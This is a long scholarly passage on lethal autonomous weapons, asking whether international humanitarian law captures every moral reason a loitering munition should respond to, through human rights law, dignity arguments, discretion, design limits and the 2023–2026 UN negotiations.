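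Christof Heyns, whose work they build on, had argued that the right to life requires a deliberate human decision about the use of force. The committee adopted the phrase "a life with dignity" while both Heyns and Shany were members, but it did not adopt his conclusion. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) makes the related argument that delegating complex, value-based judgements to weapons violates human dignity, and therefore international law. He is more concerned with speed than with autonomy, and wants designers to slow weapons down enough for people to reason about what they are doing. He also accepts that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully in certain circumstances.

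Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the obligation's existence is in doubt, that states may not accept it, and that, like their moral argument, it could give way to other considerations. Even if their argument succeeds, it establishes that states must keep a person involved, but not which soldiers the munition should spare.

Much of the other human rights work on these weapons also gives reasons to question how governments build them and what they do after an attack, and the munition doesn't need to respond to those reasons in flight. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013, Heyns called on states to declare moratoria on testing, producing, deploying and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* covers the whole life of a weapon. It argues that developing and training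 AI weapons would probably require mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy. After an unlawful killing, the right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute serious violations.

### A soldier whom the brigade could capture

Human rights law bears more directly on what a weapon does when an enemy could be captured. Suppose an enemy scout swims the river at night, loses his way and falls asleep in a boathouse two kilometres behind the brigade's lines. He has a rifle but no radio, and no comrades nearby. A patrol has found him and could take him prisoner without danger. A small munition with a target profile for people is already overhead.

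Humanitarian law, as usually read, allows the brigade to kill him whether or not he is asleep. The police standard requires the brigade to capture him, because he threatens nobody and the patrol can capture him safely.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance reaches the same result as the police standard, but under humanitarian law. It would limit force to what is necessary, even against lawful targets. One of its examples is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant sending targeting information to an attacking air force. If the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to capture him without additional risk. The ICRC expected the limit to matter mainly in situations like this, and much less in large battles.

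Shany and Shereshevsky explain that the ICRC had to derive this duty from the principles of humanity and military necessity, because no explicit rule requires capture. Many states and military lawyers rejected it. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, called his reply "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". He objected that the ICRC was applying police standards to soldiers in battle.

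In 2013, Ryan Goodman offered a firmer legal basis for a duty to capture rather than kill. He argued that humanitarian law already implies this duty in narrow circumstances, because it protects people who can no longer defend themselves and bans unnecessary suffering. Schmitt replied that the law contains no such duty, express or implied.

| View of the law | Must the brigade capture the scout? | Does the duty come from outside humanitarian law? |
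|---|---|---|
| Parks and Schmitt on humanitarian law | No | There is no duty |
| The ICRC's guidance and Goodman | Yes | No |
| The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion | Only if humanitarian law requires it | No |
| Article 2 of the European Convention, read literally and without a derogation | Yes | Yes |
| The police standard under the Covenant | Yes, if it applies | Yes |

In a 2006 judgment on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army may not kill a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. The court drew this requirement partly from Israeli domestic law and thought it especially practical in occupied territory. The judgment concerned civilians who join the fighting, so it doesn't protect an enemy soldier like the scout. But it shows that a court can require capture even when its government denies that human rights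 treaties apply.

Parks and Schmitt have the better argument about the text, since no treaty rule requires an army to capture a soldier who has not surrendered. Morally, though, the scout has a stronger claim to be spared than the tank crew. If the munition lets the crew go, they may fight again next week, which was the sergeant's objection at Anzio. A captured scout is as much out of the war as a dead one, and he may have useful information. The brigade gains almost nothing by killing him, apart from not having to guard and feed him.

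If humanitarian law permits the killing, as Parks and Schmitt say, the scout's life seems to be a reason to hold fire that the law omits, which would count against the exhaustiveness claim. A defender of the claim can avoid this by siding with the ICRC and Goodman, but must then give up some of the clarity that made humanitarian law attractive as a final standard, because someone would have to judge in each case whether capture was feasible and safe.

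A munition can't take prisoners, so it would respond to the possibility of capture by holding fire while the patrol went in. It might not be able to tell from the air whether the patrol was close enough or the capture was safe, but the commander could forbid target profiles for people in any area that the brigade securely holds. The weapon and its commander together would then track that possibility without the munition having to recognize it.

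### The same munition at a checkpoint

Suppose that six months later the brigade occupies a town across the river, and the fighting is 200 kilometres away. The commander puts the same munition over a checkpoint, set to hit anyone who runs through carrying a gun. One night a smuggler with a hunting rifle on his back runs through to avoid arrest.

Humanitarian law still applies in occupied territory and requires the army to restore public order as far as possible. But soldiers cannot use its rules on attacking an enemy to decide when they may shoot a smuggler. In its 2004 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that only the Hague Regulations' section on occupation applied in the West Bank at that time, not the section on hostilities. The UN Human Rights Committee holds soldiers on law enforcement missions to the same standard as police. Under that standard, they may kill a smuggler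 only if he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and nothing less will stop him.

A munition that followed only the rules for attacking an enemy would sometimes meet the police standard by accident. If it recognized a smuggler as a civilian, it would hold fire. But it would also hold fire on a robber about to shoot a hostage for reasons unconnected with the war, even though police might lawfully kill him. If it identified a man asleep at home as a member of an enemy armed group, it might strike him when the police standard would require an arrest. Humanitarian law would not apply at all if a city's police force used the munition in peacetime.

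The exhaustiveness claim is therefore false for autonomous weapons in general. The defender loses little by limiting it to hostilities, since nobody thought the laws of war were a complete guide to policing. But the commander must then keep track of whether the munition is being used in hostilities, which can change within an hour. For example, enemy commandos might attack the checkpoint on the same night as a food riot. Shany and Shereshevsky note that lawyers often disagree about which body of law governs occupations, counter-terrorism operations and low-intensity conflicts.

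The police standard is also much harder to put into a target profile, which describes what a person or vehicle looks like to a sensor. The standard depends on what someone is about to do and whether a warning, a barrier or a few minutes' wait would stop them. Loading the munition with tear gas would not solve the problem, because the committee says that police may use less-lethal weapons only when gentler measures have failed or clearly would fail, and that only properly trained officers may use them. Heyns warned in his 2013 report that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorize their own people.

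Under human rights law, a court can judge a killing even when no one decides at the last moment. The European Court of Human Rights examines how a state planned and controlled an operation, as well as the actions of those who used the force. It established this in a 1995 case about three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar. The soldiers honestly but wrongly believed that the three were about to set off a bomb. The court did not fault the soldiers for acting on that belief, but it ruled against Britain by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. With an autonomous weapon, people make nearly all their decisions at the planning stage, so a court applying this test to the checkpoint would examine the target profile, the orders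 and the commander's decision to put the munition there.

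## Do the people at risk have claims that a weapon must track directly?

The families on the bridge had no part in designing, ordering or launching the munition. The sources of relevant reasons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name, such as operators and legislators, are all people who help make, use or regulate the weapon, not people it endangers. The families' interest in surviving may count in its own right, or it may count only because humanitarian law requires those responsible for the munition to spare them.

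Mecacci and Santoni de Sio came close to this problem with an example about a self-driving car. John is going home late from work when the car reaches the scene of a crash and slows down. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The controls stop responding. The car pulls over with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency services, and tells John to put on his safety vest and get out.

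Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain this behaviour by saying both that the car puts the victims' interests above the driver's will and that it complies with a legal duty to rescue, which is more distal than John's plan to go home. These explanations diverge in a country with no duty to rescue strangers, where a car that tracked the law would let John drive on but one that tracked the victims' interests would still stop. They don't choose between these cars. They say they are not necessarily campaigning for vehicles that respond to crash victims' interests, and that which reasons a system should track "remains a normative question".

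### Three ways for an interest to count

A person can have an interest in something without wanting it. An unconscious crash victim wants nothing at that moment but still has an interest in being rescued. This difference matters more in war, because the people at risk include the enemy. The tank crew want to live, but they also want to reach the bridge, and a munition that responded to everything its targets wanted would have to help them win. Only their lives, not their war aims, could plausibly count in their own right as a normative reason.

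One answer is that interests count only through law. On this answer, the woman on the bridge matters because the rule of distinction protects civilians, and only as much as the law provides. This gives engineers something to test, but it doesn't easily explain why the law protects her. People often say that the law represents her interests as a lawyer represents a client's, but a client has interests before she hires a lawyer. If states repealed the rule of distinction, there would be as much reason as before not to bomb her. The sensible version of this answer therefore accepts that her interests exist independently of the law and claims that the law accounts for them completely.

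Another answer is that her life is a reason to hold fire whether or not any commander or minister accepts it or it is recognized in a treaty. Critics may object that this has little to do with human control, because if the munition spares her for a reason that everyone in command rejects, it is hard to say who is controlling it. She does not control it, just as a pedestrian does not control a car that brakes for him. But the commanders are part of the system that has to track reasons. If they reject a good reason and the munition therefore does not respond to it, the human part of the system has failed. The remedy is to persuade or replace the commanders, so nobody has to build a munition that overrides them.

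The third answer is that her interests count through someone who speaks for her, as a guardian does for a young child in court. The Geneva Conventions allow a neutral state, called a protecting power, to look after one side's people when they are in the other side's hands. At the crossing, the village mayor might tell the brigade that families cross after midnight because artillery shells the road by day, which the commander could not have learned from a treaty. But if the mayor has fled and nobody speaks for the families, bombing them does not become acceptable. A spokesman helps a commander learn people's interests and gives those people some influence, but he is worth listening to only because their interests already matter.

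The third answer therefore depends on the second. To choose between the first two, we need to know whether the law's account of people's interests is complete.

### What the law leaves out

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) summarizes protections for people such as civilians, the wounded and anyone who surrenders. These protections mainly concern attacks, but people near an autonomous weapon have other interests too.

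| Interest | What humanitarian law provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian's life | A ban on direct attack, except while the civilian takes a direct part in the fighting | Incidental deaths that are not excessive |
| A soldier's life | Protection after surrender, capture or a disabling wound | Protection at nearly all other times |
| Freedom from fear | A ban on violence and threats meant mainly to terrorize civilians | Fear that is only a side effect |
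| An explanation | A principle that families have a right to know what happened to their relatives | A general duty to tell them why a strike took place |
| Redress | Compensation from a state that broke the rules, usually paid to another state | Payment for lawful harm |

Lawful incidental deaths show most clearly what it would mean to track each person's claim. The proportionality rule limits the total harm an attack may do to civilians, but it doesn't govern how the risk is shared among them. Suppose the munitions over the eastern road can dive from three directions, each passing over a different farmhouse, and each munition has a 1 in 100 chance of falling short and killing someone inside. The brigade expects to make six strikes that week. If every munition takes the same approach, the family under it faces a nearly 6% chance of a death. If the strikes alternate among the three, each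 family faces about a 2% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.06 in both cases, the military advantage is the same, and the law permits either plan.

Most people would think it unfair to put all the risk on one family when two could share it with no increase in total harm. If they are right, a munition should sometimes pass up a lawful strike over the first house and make an equally lawful one over the second. The reason would be each family's separate claim, since the switch doesn't reduce the total harm. This is a better counterexample to the exhaustiveness claim than mercy towards the tank crew, because the families pose no threat and the brigade gives up nothing. A defender of the exhaustiveness claim could reply, as a strict utilitarian would, that only the total matters. A lawyer might instead argue that the duty of constant care covers fairness between civilians, but that is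 a broad reading of "constant care".

Fear affects how a weapon should fly more than when it should fire. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view that autonomous weapons are likely to cause civilians severe dread, because usually only one side has them, their behaviour is hard to predict or understand, and they may mistake civilians for fighters. Birnbacher thinks the mental pain could be bad enough to violate a person's dignity, though remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause similar fear. If the munition could watch the road equally well from above empty fields, it should probably circle there and not over the village. But the interests of people at risk can conflict, since waiting longer for the tank crew to leave prolongs the dread of anyone who can hear the munition.

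Explanation and redress come after a strike, so a munition in flight can support them only by keeping good records. The Geneva Academy wants people to stay involved enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, want weapons to give reasons for their actions that users can understand, but they are mainly thinking of operators who have to decide whether to trust the machine. A mother whose son died in a lawful strike needs a different kind of explanation, and she can't get it from a trial, because nobody committed a crime.

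Some lawyers would make states pay for all the damage their autonomous weapons do to civilians, regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that payment cannot replace punishing war criminals. That is true, but compensation without fault would still help victims, whose losses do not depend on anyone's guilt.

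### A duty to consider each person

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two international lawyers, argue that an attacker owes each person at risk more than compliance with a list of rules. They first presented the idea in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, use it to explain the common intuition that machines should not decide to kill. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to diplomats in Geneva, gives a short version, which runs roughly as follows:

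1. Older laws of war treated war as a fight between whole peoples. The Lieber Code expected an enemy's citizens to share its hardships.
2. Most wars now set a state against armed groups, often where no government can protect civilians. The state's army decides what happens to these people, so it owes them some protection as individuals.
3. An army in this position resembles a public authority. Administrative law requires an authority to consider each decision in the light of its purpose and of the rights and interests of those affected. It may not tie its own hands in advance.
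4. Humanitarian law's duty of constant care therefore requires attackers to exercise discretion until the last moment before they fire.
5. An autonomous weapon can't exercise discretion, because it can't reflect on its own thinking as a person can. Its programmers have settled its responses beforehand.
6. Such a weapon may not make the final decision to kill, even if its results comply with humanitarian law.

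Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule against deciding in advance. A benefits office that refuses every late application unread fails to respect the applicants, even if nearly all the refusals are correct. It will also make worse decisions over time, because nobody can foresee every case.

Lieblich also appeals to equality. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated data processing. If states won't let a computer alone make such decisions about their own citizens, he doubts that they may let one decide whether foreigners die.

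Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that programmers and commanders exercise discretion beforehand. Lieblich replies that a commander who can't foresee what the weapon will do has not exercised discretion over it, and that a weapon whose behaviour she can foresee exactly is too simple to apply humanitarian law. The second claim goes too far, since a system that shoots down only incoming shells can be both predictable and lawful. His reply to a comparison with bullets is better. A bullet can't reconsider either, but almost nothing can change before it hits, while the munition may circle for six hours. He accepts that landmines may be objectionable for the same reason.

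In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, Bassok (2020) attacks the contrast Lieblich and Benvenisti draw between machines and soldiers. Bassok follows Raz in holding that the point of an order is to relieve soldiers of the need to exercise discretion. Soldiers must disobey only manifestly unlawful orders. If military lawyers have cleared every order, Lieblich and Benvenisti can no longer distinguish a soldier from an autonomous weapon. Bassok thinks an emotional difference remains, because what a soldier sees in front of him may move him to refuse a cleared order. This is a good argument against requiring whoever pulls the trigger to exercise fresh discretion, but it leaves open whether the people who give and clear the orders have a duty to exercise it.

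Two steps of Lieblich's argument are weaker. The second fits the river crossing badly, because two states' armies are fighting there and the village has its own government. It fits an occupied town or a war in a failed state much better. The fifth was stronger in 2016 than it is now, because AI systems can increasingly check their own reasoning and handle situations that nobody listed in advance. Lieblich limits his conclusion to weapons that lack true discretion, so it might eventually not apply to better machines.

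He extends the duty to enemy soldiers more cautiously. If killing them is morally justified because they are presumably a threat, and not just because they wear a uniform, someone should consider whether a particular soldier is an exception.

Discretion matters for the exhaustiveness claim because officials exercise it within their legal powers. If an attacker must exercise discretion for the tank crew's sake before a lawful strike, facts about the crew must sometimes be able to prevent the strike. Otherwise, considering them would be pointless. Lieblich and Benvenisti base the duty partly on humanitarian law, so a defender of the claim could reply that the law already contains it. But the law would then contain only an instruction to consider people's interests, with no rule for how much weight to give them.

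### Dignity and the imagined soldier

A flexible enough machine might satisfy Lieblich's concern about the quality of decisions. The arguments from dignity are mainly about respect, and it is less clear that a machine could ever show that.

Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law itself presupposes human judgement. According to Sharkey, Asaro thinks the rules of humanitarian law are quite unlike those of chess. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, an attacker must judge how much harm the civilian's actions do, how directly they cause it, and whether the civilian means to help one side against the other. Lieblich quotes Asaro as saying that due process includes a right to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding".

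In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates whether machines *can* target properly from whether they *should*. He would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives, though he accepts some autonomy under meaningful human control. He argues that a machine reduces its target to an object to destroy, that the target cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, and that the people in whose name the machine kills lose the chance to make a moral decision. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners have a tactical reason to put dignity first, because if they object only that these weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers, the weapons become acceptable once they can.

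Sharkey reports that a study for the Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, distinguishes two kinds of dignity argument. One is that the killer has a duty to exercise human judgement before taking a life. The other is that the victim has a right to be able to appeal to another person's humanity, and only this argument rests on a claim of the people at risk.

The difference shows in what those people would choose. Suppose the woman on the bridge has a 1% chance of dying if the munition selects the targets, and a 5% chance if exhausted soldiers do. She would surely choose the munition, and if the right is hers, she could presumably waive it. The tank crew might choose the soldiers, who sometimes spare people. A Kantian could reply that nobody may trade dignity away, but it would be odd to protect hers by making her five times as likely to die.

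"Dignity" is also a vague standard. Some writers use it to mean a worth that every human has and nobody can take away, while others mean a standing that humiliation can damage. Birnbacher restricts it to a few individual rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated or treated merely as a means. He thinks civilians have a stronger complaint than soldiers, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though many conscripts can't.

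Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't ruled by fear or anger. Few real soldiers in a firefight consider the value of the life they are about to take. Heller also denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything, since it follows targeting rules that people gave it. People bombed from 25,000 feet are as faceless to the crew as they would be to a machine. A victim usually can't tell whether a human or a machine launched the missile. She might prefer a machine, because it kills without hatred and can't look at her and refuse her mercy.

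In his 2025 reply to critics, Heller also disputes that applying humanitarian law always takes human judgement. Most of its rules depend on visible things such as uniforms, raised hands and white flags, because soldiers could not follow rules that required them to read minds. He accepts that some cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement.

The comparison with bombers is a serious problem for anyone who condemns only autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that such a critic needs a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Critics have not agreed on one. Sharkey supports a ban, yet she concludes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that campaigners shouldn't rely on the dignity argument alone.

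Heller's charge of idealization is less decisive. Judges can be tired and prejudiced, but defendants still have a right to a judge. Heller could answer that defendants would give up this right if a machine's verdicts were clearly fairer, and some of them would. Whether the others would be wrong to keep it depends on whether human judgement matters apart from its results. Heller admits he can't refute someone who thinks it does.

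The philosopher Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which doesn't disrespect the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she overlooks the difference between checking that a target is legitimate and valuing the life at stake. The fixed-verdict test checks for this difference. But they conclude that a human moral agent must make the decision, even when only combatants are at risk, so a change in the munition's behaviour would not satisfy them. The same is true of Heyns. Like Human Rights Watch in its argument from dignity, all three object to letting the munition decide at all.

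The victim's right to appeal is different, because engineers could provide part of it. Besides making a warning pass, the munition could hold fire if anyone raised their hands or waved something white, and send pictures to the soldier who launched it. If the tank crew's claim is to a real chance of changing the outcome, this munition might give them a better chance than an artillery battery 30 kilometres away would. But their claim may instead be to a hearing from another human being, which the munition could provide only while its radio link worked.

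## How could reasons beyond existing law reach a weapon, and what have states agreed?

Tracking is a condition on the whole system of people, rules and machines, so somebody in that system only has to recognize a reason and turn it into something the munition at the river can detect. The munition itself doesn't have to work out what public conscience requires, or what anyone owes the families on the bridge. Suppose voters come to believe that their army should not kill enemy soldiers when it would lose little by sparing them. They press the defence minister, who orders a new rule. A staff officer drafts it, an engineer adds it to the munition's software, and the soldier at the crossing loads it. Because of what the voters believe, the munition now waits for the tank crew to leave, using only a clock and tests for whether a vehicle is moving and whether people are standing near it.

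The system tracks the voters' belief only if a different belief would have led it to behave differently. This can fail if the minister ignores the voters, the officer writes the rule so narrowly that it never applies, or the sensor misses four men in a ditch at night. Each step also replaces a general reason with a simpler one that fits some cases badly. For example, a rule that protects people standing outside a stationary vehicle would also protect a crew who had climbed out to lay mines.

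In 2021 Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework that can help find such breaks. It divides control into a technical layer (the machine itself), a socio-technical layer (the people who operate it) and a governance layer (the institutions that supervise them), and covers each before, during and after the weapon's use. When Verdiesen and her colleagues compared the framework with the Dutch armed forces' existing controls, they found gaps for autonomous weapons. At the crossing, a parliament can set policy before the launch and hold an inquiry after a strike, but it can do nothing during the munition's six hours in the air. Anything it wants the munition to respond to in that time must already have reached the soldier or the software.

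### A new treaty rule

A treaty can give effect to reasons that many governments share and can state in general terms, such as the belief that no machine should select a person as a target. It usually outlasts the government that signed it, and it restrains rivals as well as a country's own army, which would suit the many survey respondents whose views depended on what other countries did.

But negotiators need wording that will work for every army for decades, so no treaty will mention a case as specific as a man holding up his trousers. A treaty doesn't bind states that refuse to join, and those may be the ones with the most advanced weapons. It also doesn't control a munition directly, because ministries, officers and engineers still have to turn its words into orders and code.

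### National policy and weapons review

A government can also act alone. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The best known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

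The 2023 version also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. Engineers might therefore have to correct a munition's ethnic bias even if it only ever struck lawful targets, a requirement that would go beyond the usual reading of humanitarian law.

Policy is easier to change than a treaty. The department can replace the directive, and when the military need is urgent, its deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. "Appropriate" also has no fixed meaning, so two administrations could apply the same sentence very differently.

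The legal review of new weapons is narrower. Reviewers apply international law as a whole, so they can consider human rights law and, on wider readings, the Martens clause. They can't reject a lawful weapon for a purely moral reason unless their government has told them to. Many governments may not be reviewing weapons properly. Ukraine's delegate said, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some states bound by treaty to review weapons have no procedures for doing so, while some that are not bound have effective ones.

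A review can also go out of date when someone changes the software. An update that lets the munition recognize a new kind of truck might change its behaviour more than a new warhead would. The French and American delegates both listed the review of modified systems among the matters that experts still had to settle, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting.

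### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement can restrict force for almost any reason, whether moral, diplomatic or tactical. They can apply to one road for one night, and a headquarters can change them within hours. The brigade already protects the clinic this way. It could also require that the munition circle for a few minutes whenever a crew is outside an immobile tank.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because a commander under pressure can ask for looser rules. Most rules of engagement are secret, so the public can't tell whether they contain the restraint it wanted. Many also rely on people to interpret phrases such as "hostile intent", and someone has to turn those phrases into speeds, distances and shapes before a munition can follow the rules.

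Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, suggested in 2023 that commanders should write "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons. She modeled them on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would think through possible situations before a mission and authorize what the weapon may do in each. Devitt intended the directives for operations that move too fast for people to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. The munition's six hours over an empty road are closer to the slow kind. In the afternoon, with time to think, the brigade commander could decide what the munition should do if a tank breaks down, if families camp beside the road, or if the enemy turns back.

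A commander's advance directive could bring moral reasons into attacks that leave no time to consider them. But people who write advance directives for their medical care often fail to foresee the illness they get, and a commander has the same difficulty foreseeing a battle. The commander is also deciding about other people's lives, so the commander's consent can't justify the decision in the way that a patient's consent justifies a decision about their own body. Eliav Lieblich would object that an authority must not settle the matter beforehand when lives depend on it. His objection is weaker if the directive requires the mission to end whenever something happens that it doesn't cover.

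### Limits built into the design

Designers can limit how long a munition flies, how far it goes, what it may attack and how many times. Through such limits, they can act on a reason for restraint without the munition having to detect it. For example, if the manufacturer supplies no target profiles for people, the munition will not attack an enemy scout asleep in a boathouse, even though it can't tell that he is asleep or distinguish a man from a patch of reeds.

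Time limits help when people learn of a reason to call off an attack after the launch. Suppose the soldier launches the munition at ten in the evening, the enemy jams the radio link at eleven, and the commander learns of such a reason at midnight. A six-hour munition can keep striking until four in the morning. If the soldier had instead been launching one-hour munitions one after another, the commander could stop further launches at midnight, and the last munition would expire before one o'clock. In a session on 1 September that the United Nations transcribed, Norway's delegate made a similar case for limiting the number of attacks before someone must authorize more.

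A hardware limit is harder for a tired officer to ignore than an order, but it is also crude. Without the profile, the munition would spare a sniper as well as the scout. A commander who finds the munition too restricted may use artillery instead, which would spare neither. More elaborate software, such as Arkin's governor, can make finer distinctions, but only between features its sensors detect and situations its programmers foresaw.

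### The power to abort

A person who can call off a strike can respond to reasons that nobody foresaw. For example, the soldier at the crossing might see on the video that one of the tank crew is holding up his trousers. An abort can only prevent a strike, so it also fits the principle that reasons beyond the law may tighten the law's limits but not loosen them.

To intervene, the soldier has to be watching, the link has to work, and there has to be enough time. If one soldier supervises 20 munitions and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the soldier must make a decision every 30 seconds on average. Singapore's delegate told the expert group that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. He therefore rejected a proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation.

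Norway replied that this would not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. Pakistan also distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander might forecast the munition's effects very carefully before launch and still be unable to stop it when the forecast proved wrong.

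All of these routes, including the power to abort, depend on somebody wanting restraint, and none guarantees it. Only a treaty can also require restraint from an enemy, and states have once before turned a moral objection to a new weapon into a treaty.

### How an objection to blinding became law

In the 1980s, armies were developing lasers that could damage eyes at long range. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Sceptics asked how it could be wrong to blind a soldier whom the law allowed an army to kill. Supporters of a ban answered that most wounded soldiers recover at least partly, while a laser that destroys the retina leaves its victim blind for life. They also appealed to humanity and public conscience.

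The United States resisted a ban for years, but in September 1995 its Defense Department prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The next month, in Vienna, states adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol, which came into force in 1998, prohibits using such lasers or transferring them to anyone. The ICRC cites the protocol, along with an 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets, as an example of a ban that came before armies had widely developed and used the weapon.

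Even if humanitarian law absorbs the moral reasons that matter, it does so only after states have acted. A defender of the exhaustiveness claim could cite this history to argue that an engineer can follow the law and leave states to update it, but the engineer could then miss reasons that states accept only later. Soldiers had an interest in keeping their eyesight before October 1995, yet if blinding lasers were lawful in 1994, an army that followed every rule of humanitarian law that year could still have used them.

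The defender's best answer is that these lasers were never lawful. Humanitarian law had long forbidden weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and some governments thought blinding lasers already broke that rule. On this view, the protocol only clarified existing law. But the older rule didn't settle whether lifelong blindness was too much to inflict on a soldier the enemy could have shot. People had to decide that by thinking about what blindness does to a person's life, and they disagreed for nearly a decade.

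The protocol also only partly reflects the reason against blinding people. It doesn't ban blinding that is an incidental effect of a legitimate use of lasers, such as an attack on a tank's optical equipment, though armies must take feasible precautions to avoid it. A gunner blinded in such an attack suffers the same harm as the victim of a banned weapon, so the reason against blinding him is the same, but the law gives it much less weight.

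The episode is therefore evidence that the law's rules did not contain every relevant reason in 1994. It doesn't prove that they are incomplete today, since the last missing reason could have been added after 1994. But it makes such completeness unlikely, because nobody in 1994 could have told from the law alone what was missing.

The ban on blinding lasers is less encouraging as a precedent for autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers caused one kind of harm that was easy to describe, and few armies depended on them. Navies have relied on some autonomous weapons for decades, and the most powerful states want more of them.

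### Eleven principles and three votes

States set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons under the convention in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must review new weapons under international law. In the introduction, they wrote that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work. States therefore agreed by consensus that ethics had a place in writing the rules, but they didn't say that a weapon or its commander had to respond to ethical reasons.

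The UN General Assembly works by majority vote, so it could go further. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, affirmed that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to them, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the problems they raise, including ethical ones. The Assembly later adopted two more resolutions on the subject.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
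|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the third, joining Russia, which had opposed all three. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to Anews, the ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

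These votes are good evidence that most governments want new rules, but the resolutions are not binding. Governments may also vote for the same resolution for different reasons. A state that can't afford advanced weapons, for example, has a strategic interest in restricting them, whatever its moral views.

### What the experts' text kept and lost

Between 2024 and 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on elements of a possible instrument. By December 2025 it had a fairly ambitious draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which repeated the Martens clause almost word for word. The draft asked states to place these weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations" is ensured. This placed ethics with the people around the machine, as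 the theory of tracking would. The draft did not name human rights law but left room for it by requiring compliance with "international law, in particular IHL".

Delegates disputed these phrases in the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 1 September, in the session that the United Nations transcribed, Israel's delegate said existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. He asked the group to delete the wider reference to international law, which he said risked importing obligations from other legal regimes, and he found the combination of legal and ethical considerations confusing. Pakistan's delegate answered that these weapons raise questions that the targeting rules don't fully cover, and gave the Martens clause as an example. Bangladesh and Panama also argued that humanitarian law is not the only relevant law.

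The same day, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to keep both the ethical considerations and the wider legal wording. It treated the lack of any explicit mention of human rights law as a flaw that later negotiations could correct.

The group adopted its final report by consensus during the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it.

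| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations in the chain of command | No reference |
| Martens clause | Repeated almost in full | Probably kept |
| Human rights law | Not named, but within "international law, in particular IHL" | Not named, and delegates disagree on whether the narrower wording includes it |

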